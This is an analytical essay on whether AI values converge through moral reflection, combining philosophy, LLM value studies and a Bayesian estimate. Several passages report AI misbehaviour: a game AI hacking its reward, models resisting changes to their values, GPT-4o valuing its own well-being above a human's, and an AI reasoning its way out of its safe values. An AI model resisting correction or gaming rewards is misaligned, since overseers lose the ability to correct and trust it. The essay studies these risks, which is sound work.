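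Finally, many past victims of injustice could organise. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that future victims may be even less able to do so than chickens. Developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though that servitude might still be wrong. People who will exist only if others choose to create them can't campaign either. Humans might also lose the ability to organise if AI systems controlled the police, armies and the means of communication that a protest movement needs.

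Other conditions could favour AI over humans in moral reasoning. An AI need not inherit human biases such as fear of strangers or the wish to defend family wealth. It could also consider far more arguments than any person has time for. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom, who compares the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because they can barely do the task. They accept that AI will probably become better than any human at moral reasoning, but they doubt that this will lead minds with different starting points to the same values.

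### Finding moral truths and caring about them

Their doubt rests on an argument with two branches. If moral realism is true, shared moral beliefs become more likely, because there is a moral truth for different minds to agree on. But that truth would probably strike most people as strange or even alien, and the further it is from what they already want, the less likely they are to act on it. They may also avoid learning it.

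The moral truth could be very unwelcome to humans. People often justify killing animals on the grounds that animals have simpler minds. A superintelligent system that applied this principle consistently might give humans about as much weight as engineers give the squirrels in a valley they plan to flood. Humans would have good reason to fear such a system even if it had reasoned correctly from this principle.

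Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner. The buyer may suspect that after years of moral reflection they would no longer believe a partner deserves special treatment. Most people would buy the present anyway, because they don't want to obey the person they would become after that reflection.

The other branch assumes that moral realism is false. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own attitudes, perhaps after some ideal process of reflection. Motivation is less of a problem here, because the good is close to what the person already wants. But people want different things, and they may also disagree about how to reflect, for instance about how to weigh intuition against simplicity. Even two people who decided to maximise total happiness could disagree about which experiences are happiest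 and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

Humans may agree now only because they have not reflected much. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whatever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart.

The argument works best against a demanding kind of convergence, like the one Moorhouse and MacAskill ask about, in which people agree closely enough to produce a future that is nearly as good as possible. Someone who only hopes that AI systems won't kill or enslave people needs much less agreement, since very different moral views forbid both. But those views are all human, so that person still needs a reason to think that minds without human starting points would share these prohibitions.

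### The comparison with mathematics

Some moral realists argue that, to be dangerous, an AI would have to be good at discovering truths that nobody can see or touch, such as those of mathematics and logic. They think moral truths are similar, so the AI should discover those too. An AI built to make paperclips would then see that making them is not worthwhile and would stop.

They sometimes support the last step with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. This seems irrational, and a fully rational being would presumably lose the indifference. Perhaps it would give up an obsession with paperclips for the same reason.

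The man in the example has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and his preferences may be consistent. A better memory or more skill at planning would only make him better at moving his pain to Tuesdays. If he is irrational, it is because he fails to respond to a good reason, which is different from being bad at prediction or at achieving his aims. Those who say that a superintelligent machine would respond to such reasons are assuming what they need to show.

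Mathematical mistakes also tend to interfere with an AI's goals, whatever those goals are. An AI with the wrong equations will build a bridge that falls down or make a bad prediction, so it has a reason to correct them. But an AI that wrongly thinks suffering is unimportant can still achieve all its goals. Requiring consistency wouldn't do much to correct this mistake either, because many incompatible moral outlooks are consistent. Moral realists can answer that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths directly. Even if so, they would have to explain why a machine trained for other purposes would have this ability.

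Dung considers a related argument by Olle Häggström. If there are moral truths, if they can be known, and if sincere moral judgements always motivate, then it seems that a superintelligence that knows everything would have to be moral. Dung replies that the third premise is about which states count as moral judgements. If a machine announced "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would say that it had not made a sincere moral judgement. The premise could therefore be true without preventing the machine from killing people.

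Perhaps few specialists accept all the premises. In the 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

Dung also points out that developers can train a system to be excellent at pursuing almost any reward. In one video game, an AI learned to collect points by going round in circles without playing the game as intended. Greater skill made it better at getting points but didn't bring its goal closer to what the designers had wanted. Dung leaves open whether skill and goals will stay independent in systems that can do a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

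### When reflection leads away from human values

Reflection could even make an AI system's values worse. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider how a system might respond to evolutionary debunking arguments like Street's. In their analogy, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

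A capable AI could apply the same reasoning to itself. It would know that humans chose its values, that evolution shaped those humans, and that people often influence the values of others in ways unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad compare such an AI to a child who rejects a strict religious upbringing after concluding that their parents used undue influence. The AI might abandon the values that made it safe through sincere, and perhaps even correct, reflection.

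Hiding the arguments from the system would probably fail. Their premises are scattered through ordinary books and websites, and a system that noticed the arguments were missing might infer that someone had hidden them because they would justify changing its values. A system trained without them could also seem safe until it came across them after deployment. Training it to accept some of them is also risky, because an AI that learned to reject favouritism toward its own group might go on to reject the idea that friends and family matter.

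For these reasons, Dale and Saad would rather AI systems change their values too little than too much. A wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, and the right response would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. Developers would need this caution much less if reflection led all minds toward good values. But if it leads only humans there, a willingness to rethink its final goals is one of the riskier traits an AI could have.

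One proposal would give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In a simple version, developers would tune three copies of one model to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral rules and a defender of common sense. An argument that misled one member would ideally fail to persuade the others. The plan depends on the members making different mistakes, and recent research on language models gives some reason to doubt that they would.

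### Whether models' values grow more alike

Language models are the first artificial systems whose apparent values researchers can survey on a large scale. If capable minds converge, these models might become more alike in their values as they improve.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found just such a trend. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which each model preferred. From the answers they estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for every outcome, using the formula

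P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) ÷ √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* is one unit better than *y* on average and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. This gives each model a list of 500 utilities, which researchers can compare with another model's list. The lists were more alike among models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning.

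The models' values converged in a sense, but the values they agreed on are less encouraging and are hardly the ones that Huemer describes. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, as one would expect from Dung's argument about goals. However, most of the more capable models were less favourable to gaining power by force.

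Later studies cast doubt on how firmly models hold such values. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models and varied the task in which each question appeared, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of preferences across topics stayed the same, but rates of exchange, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. So the general pattern that Mazeika and colleagues found may be real, but the exact rates should not be taken as fixed properties of a model.

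*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences are consistent. If someone prefers A to B, they should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family passed.

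| Model | Without time to reason | With time to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one, which conflicts with the claim that coherence simply grows with capability. All three models did better when given time to reason. This mildly supports the view that reflection makes values more coherent, though coherent values can still be bad.

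### Closer to humans or further away

Studies comparing models with people disagree about the direction of change. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Models with ten times as many parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) were about 21% closer to human preferences. At that rate, halving the distance would take roughly a thousandfold increase in parameters. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, and evidence that models' judgements of particular cases often conflict with the principles they state.

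Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying answers in an exam or a girl taking the car against her father's orders. He compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. They gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority.

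That is roughly the direction of the liberalisation trend, so a believer in convergence for all minds could take it as a sign that machines are continuing the trend. A simpler explanation is that developers tune their models to avoid harm and unfairness, and may do so more thoroughly with their best models. Kirgis says that his study can't identify the cause, but models from the same developer tended to resemble each other, which is what tuning would produce. The human ratings also came from a single sample of Americans, in a survey published in 2015, which is a narrow standard for humanity.

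*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) also reports differences between developers' models. The researchers gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values. In over 220,000 cases at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially. The top priority tended to be ethical responsibility for Anthropic's Claude models, emotional depth for Google's Gemini, and efficiency for the models from OpenAI and xAI. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these numbers overstate how often models disagree in ordinary use. But the results do show that capable models can still have different priorities when their makers want different things.

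### Shared training and shared mistakes

Even if the 23 models' values had converged completely, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among 23 separate civilisations. Developers train their models on largely the same books and websites, all written by humans until recently, and then tune them by similar methods. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explains the convergence they found. This is Galton's problem again, because the models are not independent cases. If the correlation between any two models were 0.5, the 23 models would have an effective sample size of about two.

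Models' mistakes suggest that models don't agree more only because they are getting better at finding the truth. That improvement wouldn't explain why their remaining errors become more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for each model's accuracy, and that the pattern was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

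Good models may give the same wrong answers because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Still, these results suggest that growing agreement between models is poor evidence that they have found the truth. The results are also a problem for Dale and Saad's parliament, because three copies of one model may adopt different moral theories and still share a weakness that none of them detects.

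*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which tested 13 models in six languages, provides the strongest evidence against the idea that models simply copy their training texts. The models' moral judgements differed considerably between languages, but their reasoning was much more similar. The researchers searched for training texts that matched the answers and found little word-for-word overlap, so the models were not just repeating the same passages. They seem to have drawn similar moral ideas from different sources. But people wrote those sources, and both convergence hypotheses predict that Arabic and Chinese writers will share some moral ideas.

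Similarity between models and humans is good news, whatever its cause. A system that has absorbed human concern for suffering is safer than one that has not, at least if the concern affects how it acts. But that concern would come from training, so developers could lose the benefit by training differently. The claim that all minds converge is stronger, because it implies that reflection would lead a system to good values even if its training had given it others.

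Researchers could test that prediction more directly by training several systems toward different final goals, keeping human moral writing out of the training as far as possible, and giving the systems time to reason about what to pursue. If their goals moved closer together without any reward for agreement, that would be a kind of evidence human history can't provide. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the systems might not be capable enough.

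### Teaching AI the direction of moral change

Another approach is to have AI learn from moral history deliberately. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry that systems trained on present-day values will reinforce those values in their users, and so preserve mistakes that later generations would have corrected. They used 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first to make a small and a large model for each century, to represent the people of that time.

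The researchers then set three tasks. In the first, an AI has to keep up with human values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to predict how they will change next. In the third, the AI and simulated humans influence each other, to test whether the AI speeds up or holds back the changes that actually happened. The researchers measure success by comparing values along 19 dimensions, using the models' answers to thousands of moral questions. They tested some simple methods and set up a public leaderboard so that others can try to improve on them.

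This project has practical weaknesses as an attempt to learn a trend. More than 99% of the documents are in English, so it mostly follows one tradition. The researchers also built each historical model by further training a modern one, Meta's Llama 3, so their thirteenth-century model had already been trained on a great deal of text about abolition and human rights. Finally, nine centuries provide only eight changes for an AI to learn from.

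Qiu and colleagues count an AI's values as more progressive when they are closer to those of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. In the 1890s, a system that perfectly predicted where educated opinion was heading would have endorsed eugenics a few years before it became popular. The method could show that machines can learn how human values changed, but they could learn this equally well whether truth, conquest or wealth drove the change.

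## A worked estimate of the update

The estimate uses three numbers for each of the four hypotheses: its probability before considering the historical record, the probability of that record if the hypothesis is true, and the probability that AI systems will converge if it is true. Nobody has measured any of these, so the values below are only illustrative. They help show which numbers matter most and how far history could reasonably change someone's mind.

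### The formula and its inputs

The probability that AI systems converge, given the record, is a weighted average:

P(AI converges | record) = Σ P(AI converges | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis | record)

The sum runs over the four hypotheses. The last term is each hypothesis's prior multiplied by its likelihood, then divided by the total of the four products.

Before any evidence from history, the calculation looks like this:

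| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that AI converges if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence for all minds | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.0700 |
| Convergence among humans only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| Prosperity and self-interest | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 |
| Selection and victory | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1250 |

The starting estimate is therefore 12.5%, and more than half of it comes from the hypothesis with the lowest prior. The 0.70 is below 1 because an AI could find good values and not act on them. The 0.10 is above 0.05 because systems trained on human writing might pick up whatever makes humans converge.

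This is not the probability that AI will be safe, because developers might train their systems to have good values even if the systems would never have reached those values through reflection.

History affects the estimate only by changing how probable each hypothesis is. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) discuss a similar problem, which is that some climate scientists doubt past temperatures can test forecasts for a climate nobody has experienced. They answer that whether past data can test a forecast depends on how each hypothesis connects the past with the future. If every hypothesis about the future fits the past equally well, the likelihood ratios are all 1 and the old data don't help. In the present calculation, the connection is the chance of AI convergence under each hypothesis about moral history. If that chance were 5% under every hypothesis,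 the estimate would stay at 5% whatever historians discovered.

### Four ways to read the record

In case 1, the only evidence is that people today approve of the values that won. They would have approved whichever hypothesis was true, so the evidence has a likelihood of 1 under each hypothesis.

Case 2 counts the features that could distinguish the hypotheses, such as reforms that went against powerful interests and the treatment of animals. The likelihoods are 0.6 for both convergence hypotheses, 0.5 for prosperity and self-interest, and 0.2 for selection and victory.

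| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the evidence | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence for all minds | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.060 | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Convergence among humans only | 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.120 | 28.2% | 2.8% |
| Prosperity and self-interest | 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 | 41.2% | 2.1% |
| Selection and victory | 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.070 | 16.5% | 0.8% |
| Total | 0.425 | 100% | 15.6% |

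Case 3 assumes that views in each country changed independently and that the rival hypotheses explain little of the trend. Case 4 rules out both rivals completely, which no historian could do.

| Case | Likelihoods, in the same order | Probabilities after the evidence | Chance that AI converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Winners' approval only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10%, 20%, 35%, 35% | 12.5% |
| 2. Distinguishing features | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 14.1%, 28.2%, 41.2%, 16.5% | 15.6% |
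| 3. Trend at face value | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 22.0%, 43.9%, 25.6%, 8.5% | 21.5% |
| 4. Rivals ruled out | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 33.3%, 66.7%, 0%, 0% | 30.0% |

Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so halving all four would leave each answer unchanged. Case 2 multiplies the odds of AI convergence by about 1.3, and case 4 multiplies them by 3.

### Why the estimate stops at 30%

Both convergence hypotheses predict the same human history, so they have the same likelihood in every case. However strong the evidence becomes, humans-only convergence therefore stays twice as probable as convergence for all minds. If every other hypothesis is ruled out, the estimate is ⅓ × 0.7 + ⅔ × 0.1 = 0.30.

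The whole calculation reduces to a short formula. Let *c* be the combined probability of the two convergence hypotheses after the evidence, and let *s* be the share of it that belongs to convergence for all minds. Then

P(AI converges | record) = 0.05 + *c* × (0.05 + 0.6*s*)

Human history can change *c* but not *s*. With *s* at one third, the formula becomes 0.05 + 0.25*c*, so a person who becomes ten percentage points more confident that reflection changed human values should become only 2.5 points more confident that AI values will converge. To go above 30%, she would need evidence about minds that aren't human, or a philosophical argument about them.

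### A doubt about case 2

Case 2 may favor convergence too much. Multiplying the rough ratios from the separate tests (independent cases, powerful interests, concern for the powerless, and persuasion) favors convergence over prosperity and self-interest by 1.2 to 1, which matches the 0.6 against 0.5 in case 2. But the same multiplication favors selection and victory over convergence by 2 to 1, while case 2 favors convergence by 3 to 1.

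Evidence outside those tests would have to make up the difference. The best candidate is the direction of the trend, which the selection hypothesis doesn't predict on its own. But the direction alone would have to favour convergence by 6 to 1 to turn odds of 1 to 2 into 3 to 1. That seems too much, because Huemer's hypothesis has a similar difficulty predicting the direction.

If the direction is not evidence either way, the likelihoods are in the ratio 0.3, 0.3, 0.25, 0.6, and the estimate falls to 10.8%. If the direction favours convergence over selection by 2 to 1, the estimate is 13.0%, almost unchanged. So a fair reading of the record could move the estimate slightly up or down, and 15.6% is near the top of the plausible range.

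### Different starting points

The next table applies the case 2 likelihoods to other priors, listed in the same order as before. The sceptic thinks it very unlikely that reflection leads every capable mind toward good values, but accepts that humans may converge. The realist thinks universal convergence is the most likely explanation even before seeing any history.

| Inputs | Before history | After case 2 | Ceiling |
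|---|---|---|---|
| Original priors: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.35 | 12.5% | 15.6% | 30% |
| First two reversed: 0.20, 0.10, 0.35, 0.35 | 18.5% | 24.1% | 50% |
| Sceptic: 0.02, 0.18, 0.40, 0.40 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 16% |
| Realist: 0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 | 31.5% | 38.5% | 58% |
| Original priors, but a 0.3 chance of AI convergence under "all minds" | 8.5% | 9.9% | 17% |
| Original priors, but a 0.3 chance of AI convergence under "humans only" | 16.5% | 21.2% | 43% |

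The choice of priors affects the estimate much more than the history does. The sceptic and the realist start about 24 percentage points apart and end about 30 points apart after seeing the same evidence. Reversing the first two priors adds six points before any historical evidence is considered, twice what case 2 adds to the original estimate.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a serious argument for the reversed priors in Forethought's essay. They argue that shared human preferences are too weak to bring people to the same precise moral view after long reflection. Something about the world itself would have to do that, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and it would probably influence other minds too. The forum writer who defends universal convergence would go further, with a three-to-one split that raises the ceiling to 55%. But the historical record contains rough agreement,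 for instance that slavery is wrong, and shared human nature seems much better able to explain that than precise agreement.

Surveys give some idea of how widely the priors could vary. Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 62% of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism. *Informal poll on moral realism among EAs at EAG Bay Area* drew about 50 responses at a conference for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Anti-realists outnumbered realists among the respondents by roughly two to one.

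Neither result translates directly into a prior for convergence among all minds, even if we treat a share of philosophers as a probability. Someone who gives realism 62% still has to ask how likely it is, if realism is true, that moral truth caused the changes in history and would draw other minds as well. If she says 65%, her prior for convergence among all minds is about 0.40, the realist's figure. If she says 16%, it is about 0.10, the original figure. (She might add a little for the chance that minds converge without any moral truth to find.)

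Published estimates of AI value convergence are hard to find. The nearest is MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be on average, compared with how good it could be, if humanity survives. He put it below 1% in *What We Owe The Future*. The arguments in Forethought's essay moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The figure also includes the possibility that people with different values reach a good future by trading with each other. It is still a useful comparison because philosophical arguments changed MacAskill's estimate a great deal, while he and Moorhouse gave past moral progress very little weight.

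They also argue that people should act much more on the assumption that values converge broadly, partly because their efforts could achieve more in that case. This argument is about where effort is most useful, so it gives no reason to raise the prior of 0.10. An AI developer may have reason to act on the opposite assumption, because precautions against harmful goals matter most if AI systems don't converge.

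### Counting one piece of evidence as several

Steele and Werndl point out that multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent. More exactly, they must be independent *given* each hypothesis. For two pieces of evidence, the general rule is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

The second factor is the probability of the second piece of evidence given the first. Suppose E₁ is that Britain gave up a profitable slave trade and E₂ is that many Britons had come to accept arguments against slavery. After learning E₁, we would expect E₂ under almost any hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio for E₂ should be close to 1.

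If British abolition favours convergence over self-interest by 2 to 1, counting it as three separate findings would inflate that to 8 to 1. The nine topics on Huemer's list and the 190 countries that have banned slavery carry the same risk of overcounting.

A related mistake is to adjust a hypothesis to fit the record and then give it credit for fitting. Climate scientists worry about this when they tune a model with past temperatures and then test it against the same temperatures. Steele and Werndl argue that using the data for both purposes is legitimate, provided that scientists assign every version of the model a starting probability without using the data.

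The selection hypothesis shows how this works. Suppose that, if selection drove moral change, there was a 25% chance beforehand that liberal societies would have a lasting advantage. The record has a likelihood of 0.5 if they did and 0.1 if they didn't. The likelihood of the whole hypothesis is then

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2

After seeing the record, a defender can reasonably conclude that liberal societies probably had an advantage, since the probability of that version of the hypothesis rises from 25% to 62.5%. But he can't then assign the whole hypothesis a likelihood of 0.5. Believers in convergence face the same restriction, because they have to average over the possibility that some other set of values was the true one.

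### Updating on what everyone already knows

People who think about AI values already know that slavery ended. Steele and Werndl give the example of a detective who finds an expensive earring and strands of hair at a murder scene and announces that the rich lady visiting the manor is the most likely killer. The detective already suspects the lady because of the earring and hair, so using them to become even more confident would be counting them twice.

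Some moral realists are in the detective's position. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, the philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, and that this is good inductive evidence for realism. Anyone who became a realist for this reason has already used the trend. If the realist's priors in the table came partly from history, they are already posteriors, and her estimate should stay at 31.5% instead of rising to 38.5%. Dividing each of her probabilities by its case 2 likelihood and rescaling them to add up to 1 suggests that she would have started at about 22% without the history. The philosophers in the PhilPapers survey also knew about abolition, so their answers can't serve as priors that exclude this evidence.

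Repeating the mistake makes it worse. Applying the case 3 likelihoods once gives 21.5%. Applying them a second time without learning anything new gives 26.9%, and a third time gives 28.9%, which is close to the ceiling.

Bayes' rule, strictly applied, has the opposite problem with old evidence. A person who is certain that something happened gives it a probability of 1, so it can no longer change any of her beliefs. Yet Einstein's theory of gravity gained support by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes several proposed solutions.

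One response is that the new evidence was the logical discovery that the theory implied the oddity in Mercury's orbit without any special adjustment. Critics object that the support seems to come from the orbit itself. Another response is to work out how likely each hypothesis makes the event, whether or not it has already happened. This works well when a theory predicts an exact number. The hypothesis that prosperity changes values makes no such exact prediction, and people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were.

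The remaining approach is to work out what a person would have believed if she had not known the evidence. Steele and Werndl recommend this for the detective, though they admit that it isn't clear how to construct such beliefs. It is even harder for moral history, because a modern reader who tried to forget that slavery ended would also have to set aside an upbringing that the end of slavery helped to shape, including her sense of which values could plausibly be true.

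A practical substitute is to imagine a well-informed observer in 1700, or preferably several from different parts of the world, and ask what they would have expected under each hypothesis. All the priors and likelihoods should come from that date. Combining a modern philosopher's confidence in realism with an eighteenth-century observer's surprise at abolition would be inconsistent.

### Explanations missing from the list

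The calculation also assumes that one of the four hypotheses is true. Steele and Werndl discuss a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed ones is correct. It is very hard to say how probable the evidence would be under the catch-all, because it doesn't specify an alternative explanation.

Suppose the catch-all gets a prior of 0.10, taken proportionally from the other four hypotheses, and AI systems have a 10% chance of converging if it is true. In case 2, the estimate is then 15.4% if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.1 and 14.5% if it is 0.9, so leaving it out makes little difference. But the missing explanation might also apply to machines. For example, any agents that bargain with each other for long enough might settle on similar rules. If the chance of AI systems converging under the catch-all is 50% instead, the estimates for the same two likelihoods are 16.5% and 22.1%.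 Adding the catch-all doesn't change the odds between the four listed hypotheses, which depend only on their relative priors and likelihoods.
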